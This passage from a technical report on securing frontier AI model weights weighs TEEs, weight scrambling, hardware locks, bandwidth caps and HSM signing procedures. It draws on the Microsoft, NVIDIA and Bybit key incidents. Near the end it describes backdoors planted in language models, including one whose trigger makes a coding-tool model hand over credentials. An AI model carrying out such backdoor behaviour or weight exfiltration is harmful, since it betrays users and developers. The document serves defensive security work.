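Preparing more masks only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and mixing a random selection of them only means the attacker has to record more outputs. Fresh masks work, but they made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

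A use limit would stop the attack only if it were below 14,346 uses. At 18 tokens a second, ordinary customers would reach that number in about 13 minutes.

Soter and TSQP, two designs that check whether an accelerator has tampered with the results, have the same weakness. They mix tests with known answers into the real work, but build those tests from a small fixed set. An attacker who learns to recognise the tests can answer them correctly and alter everything else.

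Keeping the whole model in a TEE avoids these problems and can work even on small devices. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a development board with a phone-class chip. The board has too little memory to reserve several gigabytes for the TEE permanently, so the system loads and decrypts each part of the model just before the chip needs it. Answers took an average of 5–28% longer to start than in an unprotected version that used the same loading method, and the model then wrote 1–5% more slowly. Its threat model excludes physical attacks on memory because the chip's TEE doesn't encrypt it, so the design protects a model from malicious software but not from an owner who opens the device.

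### Alternatives to a TEE

Scrambling the weights in memory takes fewer resources than using a TEE. Software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can easily tell which part belongs where. The software that *CloakLM* describes loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in pages of 2 MB. It also floods the link to the accelerator with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

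The developers tested it against two known attacks. In the first, a thief copies the accelerator's memory and tries to put the pages back in order. In about eight hours, this attack could rebuild models of up to 11 GB without the scrambling, but no more than 64 MB with it. In the second, a thief listens to the link while the server loads a model. The developers emulated the listening device in software and used a small image classifier as the target. The defense cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

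Once the model had loaded, the scrambling caused no measurable delay, provided the software didn't repeat it too often. Flooding the link added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. It also raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, but that would do little to deter a patient thief.

The memory test is also weaker than it looks. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have about 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders, far too many to try one after another. But a thief might not need to, because each page still holds about a million readable weights, and their values might reveal which pages belong together. The developers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and want rebuilding a stolen model to cost more than training a new one. A failed attempt of eight hours is far from proving that it would. Anyone who controls the server's software can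 also read the correct order, so scrambling is a reasonable addition to a TEE but a poor replacement for one.

Another approach is to make a stolen copy useless on other hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues) tests two kinds of lock. Soft locks train the model to work well only with a number format or arithmetic shortcut that the authorised hardware supports. Hard locks encrypt or shuffle the weights with a key derived from the physical quirks of a particular chip.

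The best soft locks worked well on small image-recognition models. One model identified 94% of pictures correctly on authorised hardware and about 10% elsewhere, the same as random guessing among ten categories. Another lock failed badly, lowering the model's accuracy by 41 percentage points on authorised hardware and by only 6 more on other hardware.

A thief can also imitate the authorised hardware in software. In the project's tests with a language model, this cut the model's speed by about 47%. Someone who has stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars can afford twice as many accelerators to make up for the slowdown, so a soft lock would mainly deter thieves with small budgets.

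The project's simplest hard-lock key comes from tiny timing differences between chips and has less than 20 bits of randomness, or about a million possible values. Each guess took about 1.3 seconds on a small test model, so one computer could try them all in 16 days and a thousand computers could do it in 23 minutes. Guessing takes longer with a bigger model, because the thief has to run the model to check each guess. A key this weak needs a guess limit, but it has none because no device counts failed guesses.

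A key derived from the state of a chip's memory at startup would have more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but current firmware doesn't give access to it. Such a key would serve much the same purpose as a wrapping key stored in the chip. With either key, the weights are readable once the authorised machine has loaded them.

Homomorphic encryption would let the model run without decrypting the weights, but it is still too slow. Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, a figure they took from earlier work. Their examples are small image-recognition models, so the figure is only a rough guide for language models. With that slowdown, a model that normally writes 30 tokens a second would need more than five minutes per token, and a 500-token answer would take almost two days. Even a method a hundred times faster would need more than three seconds per token.

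### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Today's products don't do this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation that includes the B100, memory isolation and code checks still depend on the main processor's TEE. The draft sets these requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights:

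| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Key storage that the main processor can't access | Malicious software on the server copying the keys |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator itself | An administrator reading the decrypted weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone tapping the wiring |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Someone probing the chip while it holds readable weights |
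| Signatures on all code | An intruder running a program that exports the weights |

To isolate memory, the accelerator must block the main processor's access to it before decrypting incoming data. It may restore access only after encrypting all outgoing data.

Signing code can't stop every leak, because an attacker might combine signed operations that are harmless individually, such as copying a block of memory and sending out a result. The draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or merging them into a few larger programs that reviewers can check as a whole. Both would slow down development, and the draft lists their practicality for training and research as an open question. The draft also bans running code interactively on the machines that hold the weights.

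Chips also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the draft calls for shielded racks that cut the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

Chip makers have to include the accelerator features before they finalise a design, so a company can't add them to accelerators it already owns. The draft advises companies to negotiate with suppliers years ahead and to test a sample of each delivery. The testers should check that the main processor can't read the protected memory, that attestation works and that the accelerator rejects unsigned code.

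### Enclosures that respond to tampering

The draft doesn't specify a type of tamper protection, though it mentions erasing secrets as one possible response to tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares two kinds of enclosure for accelerators. Petrie and Aarne want to let developers prove that they are following rules or treaties on AI, but a thief who wants to open the hardware poses a similar problem.

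A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which can be enough to deter a developer who wants to cheat without getting caught. It is much less useful against weight theft, because finding a broken seal doesn't get the weights back. A tamper-responding enclosure disables the accelerator before the attacker reaches its secrets. To protect weights, it would have to erase both the keys and the decrypted weights from memory.

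Erasure is less risky here than in an HSM because the accelerator holds only copies. After a false alarm, the company can load the model onto another machine. But Petrie and Aarne propose permanently disabling the accelerator, so false alarms would still be expensive. If each of 10,000 accelerators had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, the company would lose about ten a year. The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat, and technicians can no longer open the hardware for routine repairs.

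Building the protection into new accelerators gives the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the changeover would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. A company that needs only one protected cluster wouldn't have to wait for the whole industry to replace its chips. It could also fit enclosures to existing accelerators, which is faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added parts from the chip.

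### Capping how fast data can leave

Thiergart and colleagues propose a cap on outgoing data that is meant to work even if everything else fails. The hardware that enforces it counts every byte and doesn't need to recognise stolen weights, so a thief gains nothing by hiding them inside ordinary-looking answers.

The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap. For three possible caps, the table shows how long it would take to send out 1 TB of weights and how much text the model could output, assuming four bytes per token.

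| Cap | Time for 1 TB to leave | Text allowed through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 25,000 tokens per second |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 2,500 tokens per second |

An intruder who can send out 1 MB a second gets the whole model if he goes unnoticed for two weeks. At 10 kB a second he needs 3.2 years, and the model may be out of date by then. He could halve the time by rounding each one-byte weight to half a byte, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. If the company keeps the model in ten protected networks and he controls them all, he can take a tenth from each, which cuts 3.2 years to about 116 days. A company should therefore calculate the cap from the smallest useful version of the model and count all its copies.

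The bandwidth cap doesn't protect keys. A 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes, so sending it out would take about three milliseconds even at 10 kB a second. A thief who already has the encrypted weight files needs only that key to decrypt them.

Such a cap is hard to combine with serving the public. The draft's protected network has no outside connections, because its main purpose is research inside the company. If a company instead applied the cap to a public service that sent 30 tokens a second to each of a million people, the cap would have to allow 120 MB a second for the answers alone. At that rate, a thief could copy out 1 TB of weights in about 2.3 hours. Splitting the service among 100 separate networks would lower the cap to 1.2 MB a second for each, and a thief who controlled only one of them would need almost ten days.

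Internal research needs much less outbound data. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan that less capable models can carry out elsewhere. Moving the weights becomes awkward because staff have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives. The draft concedes that training one model across several sites might become impossible.

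A cap also doesn't stop distillation, because distillers collect the same answers that the cap has to let through. Anthropic has alleged distillation by three Chinese developers involving 16 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token, the answers would total 64 GB, which could leave in under 18 hours at 1 MB a second. At 10 kB a second, this would take 74 days, but the service could then write for only about 83 customers at a time.

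## Preventing misuse of signing keys

An HSM can use a signing key without releasing it, but an intruder who can send requests to the HSM may still get harmful files signed. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange by tricking its staff into approving a false request, without stealing any of the staff's keys.

### What the device signs

To sign a model, a server runs the weight files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 32-byte digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A server that reads 2 GB a second needs about eight minutes to compute the digest of 1 TB of weights. It then sends the digest to the HSM, which returns a signature of about 64 bytes.

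An HSM can't learn anything about a file from its digest. The digests of a genuine program and one that leaks weights both look like random numbers, so an HSM that checks only permissions will sign either. If an intruder takes over the server that submits new programs for signing, he can send the digest of his own program and get back a signature that every other machine accepts, despite any guess limit or tamper sensors.

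An attacker who can send signing requests to a hardware security module (HSM) but cannot copy the key is worse off than one who has copied it, because the HSM can log and limit his requests. But any signatures he obtained before the company locked him out will work until other machines stop accepting them.

### Sorting keys by task

A company can control a key more strictly if it needs signatures from it less often. The table compares four signing tasks and shows roughly how often a large AI company does each. An access token is a short signed statement that a service accepts in place of a password.

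| What the key signs | Typical frequency | Damage from one false signature | Can people approve each use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | A few times a week | Servers load an altered model, perhaps with a hidden backdoor | Yes |
| Inference code | A few times a day | Servers run a program that leaks the weights | Yes, for code that handles protected weights |
| Firmware | A few times a year for each type of machine | An attacker controls the machine below its operating system and can switch off other protections | Yes, and with more approvers than for other keys |
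| Access tokens | Thousands a second | An attacker gets into one account until the token expires | No |

Each task needs its own key. If one key signed everything, the HSM would have to sign thousands of items a second without human approval, and an intruder could get a firmware image signed by submitting it among the tokens.

Requiring approvals for inference code slows research. Thiergart and colleagues want all code tested and signed before it runs on systems with direct access to protected weights, and they require two people to authorise critical operations on the protected models. A researcher who changes a program 20 times a day can't wait for two colleagues to approve each change. The company can give researchers a key that signs experimental code automatically, provided that the servers holding protected weights reject its signatures.

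Access tokens need different controls because a service that issues 1,000 a second issues 86.4 million a day. The company can make each token valid for one account and one hour. It can also keep the main key in an HSM and use it only to certify a new temporary key each hour, which a faster machine uses to sign tokens. The HSM then makes 24 signatures a day, and someone who steals a temporary key can use it only until it expires.

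### Stolen keys at Microsoft and NVIDIA

Three well-documented incidents show how far hardware storage, guess limits and an independent display of the signing request can prevent key misuse. In two of them, attackers had copies of the keys, and in the third they only had to alter a request.

| Incident | Would hardware storage have helped? | Would a guess limit have helped? | Would an independent display have helped? |
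|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Probably | No | No, because people don't approve tokens |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Yes, by keeping the keys out of the stolen files | Only together with hardware storage | No, because the attackers signed on their own computers |
| Bybit, 2025 | No, it was already in use | No | Yes, if the approvers could understand what it showed |

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The intruders forged access tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, according to the official *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, wrote the review.

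Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major cloud outage. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys, so the key still worked in 2023.

The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company's mail system developers assumed that a software library checked which accounts a key was valid for. The library checked only the signature, so a consumer key could open the mailboxes of government departments.

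Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft first wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key leave the protected signing system. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft, which had investigated 46 hypotheses, did not know how or when the theft happened.

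An HSM that generated the key and never exported it would have prevented a leak through an ordinary server's memory. Hardware storage is a likely remedy, but not a certain one, because it is unknown how the group obtained the key. Nothing in either account suggests that the group guessed a PIN.

Other measures would have helped even after the theft. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and giving customers separate keys. It also recommends that services record every token they issue, so that they can reject a token with a valid signature but no matching record. After an attack in 2009, Google rebuilt its system to rely on such records as far as possible. The Board accepts that traditional HSMs may be unworkable at some scales, but says companies should still isolate their keys.

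Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has moved its token-signing keys into HSMs and an isolated part of Windows, and now replaces them automatically. The company has also moved its consumer signing service to virtual machines protected by TEEs. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises a November 2025 report, says the company has done the same for about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they don't measure how well the new system would withstand an intruder who can send it requests.

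In early 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole a large number of files from NVIDIA and leaked them online. The files included two code-signing certificates, which identify a program's publisher, and the private keys needed to sign with them. NVIDIA (2022) said in its security notice that the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018.

Threatpost reported that criminals used the two expired NVIDIA certificates to sign password-stealing tools, remote-control programs and a Windows driver, which has deep access to the operating system. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) explains that Windows accepted drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015, even expired ones, to keep old hardware working. The older NVIDIA certificate met this condition. The newer one became valid on 27 July 2015, two days before the cutoff, and Threatpost reported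 that Windows still recognised both.

If the keys had been in an HSM that forbade export, the thieves could not have leaked them with the other files, though they might have requested some signatures while they were inside the network. Destroying the keys when the certificates expired would have prevented the leak just as well and cost almost nothing. A password on a key file is weaker protection, because a thief who has copied the file can guess the password offline.

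Nvidia depended on others to block malware signed with its leaked certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) quotes a security consultant who expected Microsoft to add the certificates to its revocation list, which would stop Windows from loading the malicious drivers. Until then, Windows administrators had to write their own rules to block the drivers.

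### Bybit's altered request

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its money in a "cold wallet", a store meant to be harder to reach than its everyday accounts. At least three people had to approve each withdrawal. On 21 February 2025, the approvers signed off on what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves emptied the wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* gives the loss as $1.46 billion.

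The approvers reviewed and approved requests on a website called Safe{Wallet}. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the Safe{Wallet} team says the North Korean group Lazarus got in through a developer's computer. Outside investigators found no flaw in the product's source code. Bybit says two security firms found no sign of an intrusion into its own systems.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the altered website behaved normally for other customers. When a Bybit approver was about to sign, it showed the expected transfer but sent the approver's device a different request, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices produced valid signatures because authorised people had told them to sign.

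Some approvers could have seen a warning on their devices. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign and said he hadn't checked the details on his Ledger hardware wallet's screen. But it is unclear how much of them he would have understood. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) blames "blind signing", in which a hardware wallet doesn't show the full meaning of a request.

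Rivas and colleagues think a device that displays each field of the request can protect people whose laptops are compromised. But they note that even a careful approver might have let the Bybit request through, because its harmful part was in a form that people can't easily read and Bybit had approved a legitimate request of the same unusual type a month earlier. They suggest an internal service that checks requests against fixed rules, and a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers.

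The same problem is worse for AI companies, because an approver who sees only a digest on a trusted screen cannot tell which file it belongs to. The display is useful only if the approver has an independent way to identify the file.

### From source code to signature

A defensible procedure makes several people and machines confirm that a digest belongs to the right file. For a new version of the inference program, it could run as follows:

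1. Two teams each make a reproducible build of the program and check that their files match.
2. A release manager writes a short statement that gives the program's name, version, purpose and digest.
3. Each approver receives the file by a separate route, computes its digest on a dedicated offline computer, and has that computer compare it with the statement.
4. Each approver who is satisfied signs the statement with a personal smart card. A random PIN and a guess limit protect the card.
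5. The HSM checks that enough approvers, say three of five, have signed exactly the same statement. It also checks that the key is meant for inference code and that the day's quota isn't used up. Then it signs the statement.
6. The company enters the signed statement in a public log.
7. Before running the program, each server checks the signature, the purpose, the log entry and the list of revoked keys.

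The guess limit plays a small role in step 4, where it stops someone who finds an approver's card from guessing the PIN. Each card holds a separate key, not a piece of the signing key as it would in secret sharing.

Each set of approvals has to apply to only one statement. If three people instead insert their cards to unlock the signing key for an hour, an intruder on the connected server can submit his own digest for signing during that hour. Not every HSM can check approvals for individual statements, so the company may need to write custom firmware and have outsiders test it.

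Giving approvers separate computers matters more than adding more approvers. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a false request, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time. If all three rely on one web page that an attacker has altered, as happened at Bybit, they will probably all miss it, and a fourth approver who uses the same page adds little protection.

Computers should compare the digests because people tend to take shortcuts. A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, and a tired approver might check only the first four and the last four. Those eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. At a million tries a second, an attacker who can vary some unimportant part of a file would find a match in about 72 minutes.

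Weights need a different first step, since hardly any company can afford to train a frontier model twice, and the two results would probably differ slightly anyway. The training system should record a digest of the weights as soon as training ends. Later steps, such as rounding the weights to a smaller number format, take little enough compute that a second team can repeat them and confirm that the file for release came from the recorded original.

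The purpose restriction in step 5 only works if servers enforce it too. Microsoft's mail system accepted a genuine signature from a key meant for something else, and a server that checks only signatures would likewise accept a firmware image signed with a model key. Entrust's manual for its nShield HSMs has a section on single-purpose keys, but an HSM can't control which signatures other machines accept.

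### Working out a signature quota

Suppose the HSM signs at most five statements a day, and an intruder who can get requests approved goes unnoticed for three days. He obtains at most

5 × 3 = 15 signatures.

This figure depends on how signatures are counted. If the quota resets at midnight and the intruder has access from Monday noon to Thursday noon, his 72 hours span four calendar days and he can get 20 signatures. If the quota instead covers the previous 24 hours, he can get only 15. Two HSMs with separate counts would double the number. The device also has to enforce the quota itself, as in Amazon's *Hardware secret usage limits*, because an intruder can ignore a limit enforced only by software on a server he controls.

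A tight quota can also expose an attacker. If staff normally use four of the five signatures allowed each day, he can take only one a day, or three over the three days, without causing a refusal. A refused request should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone raises the quota.

For firmware, even one signature may be too many, because a quota limits signatures but not installations. The same signed file can go to 10,000 machines, and an attacker who wants the weights may need only one of those machines.

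The company can reduce the damage by making each firmware signature valid only for a named group of 100 machines. The intruder's 15 false signatures then affect at most 1,500 of the 10,000 machines. But a genuine update for all 10,000 takes 100 signatures, or 20 days at five a day. That is acceptable for routine updates but much too slow for fixing a flaw that attackers are already using.

A waiting period is often a better addition. Machines could reject new firmware until its log entry is 48 hours old, while staff check the log against the list of approved releases every day. If they find an unexpected entry, they can block the file before any machine installs it. Urgent fixes would need an exception, approved by more people than usual.

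Quotas have little value for access tokens. A service that issues 1,000 tokens a second makes about 259 million in three days, so any workable quota would allow millions of false ones. Quotas also don't restrain an attacker who has copied a key, as Storm-0558 had, and who can then sign without the company's HSM.

### Public logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't change without others noticing. Web browsers rely on such logs to detect false website certificates. For a signing key, the log gives the company a list of every signature its servers will accept, including any a thief made elsewhere.

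The log arranges its entries in a tree. It computes a digest for each entry, joins the digests in pairs, computes a new digest for each pair, and repeats this until one digest is left at the top. This top digest changes if anyone alters or deletes an entry. The operator needs only 20 digests, or 640 bytes, to show that an entry belongs to a log of about a million, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. A server can check these digests almost instantly.

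A dishonest operator could still show servers one version of the log and the company another. To prevent this, several independent organisations can check that each new version of the log contains everything in the old one, then sign its top digest. Servers then accept a log entry only if, say, three of the five have signed.

If a thief signs a file with a copied key, servers reject it unless he logs the signature, which lets the company see it. The log gives no protection unless someone at the company compares it with the approved releases. The Board's advice to keep a record of issued tokens uses the same principle, with a private database in place of a public log.

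An AI company that publishes log entries reveals how often it releases models. If it publishes a plain digest of secret weights, a buyer of stolen weights can also confirm that they are genuine, which would help the thief sell them. The company can prevent this check by adding a long random value to the data before computing the digest and giving that value only to its own servers.

### Replacing and revoking keys

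Replacing a key limits how long a stolen copy remains useful only if other machines stop accepting the old key. Windows, for example, still accepted NVIDIA's certificates even though they had expired. To replace a key completely, the company must configure servers to trust the new key and reject new signatures from the old one, and it must destroy every copy of the old private key.

Older models may still be in use after their signing key has been retired. The log records when each signature first appeared, so servers can accept signatures logged before the retirement date and reject later ones. They can't rely on the date in the signature itself, because anyone with the key can write a false one.

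After a theft, the company needs to know when the key leaked so that it can keep the signatures logged before then. If it doesn't know, as Microsoft didn't, it has to treat every signature that it can't match to an approved release as suspect, and it is safest to sign everything again with a new key. Signing 40 models and programs again at a quota of five a day would take eight days, so the recovery plan should include a higher emergency quota, approved by more people than an ordinary release.

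Good records make it more likely that the company can find out when a key was stolen. The Board recommends logging all access to systems that hold important keys, and keeping the logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed to trace the theft.

Firmware keys are the hardest to replace, because the matching public key may be built into the chip. The company or chip maker can plan for this by using the permanent signing key only to certify a second key, which signs the firmware. The permanent key stays in an offline HSM and is used once or twice a year. If someone steals the second key, the holders certify a new one and tell the machines to reject the old one. If someone steals the permanent key, software can't repair the damage unless the chip already contains a spare public key.

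Revocation also has to reach machines that are offline. A server on an isolated network might get its list of revoked keys on an encrypted drive once a week, and until the next drive arrives it would accept a key the company knows is stolen. It is safer for the server to refuse to load anything when its list is too old, but a missed delivery could then stop the service.

### Signing weights and what it proves

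The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, published a specification for signing models in 2025. A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and the table that turns text into tokens. The specification covers them with one signature:

1. A program computes the digest of each file and lists the names and digests in a manifest.
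2. The signer signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file next to the model, so the model files themselves don't change.
3. A server that receives the model computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature.

If someone changes, removes or renames a listed file, the comparison fails. For a model with 200 files of 5 GB each, ten machines can each compute 20 of the digests at the same time, and the manifest takes up only a few dozen kilobytes. The HSM that holds the signing key still receives one short digest.

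The specification allows a company to sign with its own key, which suits the procedure above, with a certificate from its existing system, or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a public service that certifies a temporary key for a few minutes after the signer logs in, and records the signature in a transparency log. The signer has no long-term private key to guard, but anyone who takes over the signer's account can sign in the signer's name. For frontier weights, a company-controlled key with several approvers is therefore the better choice.

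The most direct benefit of signing is detecting small changes that ordinary testing would miss. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could easily overlook the backdoor. Changing even one parameter changes the file's digest, so the signature check would catch a backdoor added after signing.

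The server has to check the signature before it opens the files. Some models still come in Pickle, a file format that can run a program as soon as it is loaded. A server that checks the signature after loading the model may already have run the attacker's program.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed these exact files, but not that the approvers understood what they signed or that the model is safe. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to add a backdoor to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the altered model ran in a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it handed over a project's credentials. If an attacker poisons the training data or plants such a backdoor before release, the developer will itself sign the harmful model, and every server will accept it as genuine.
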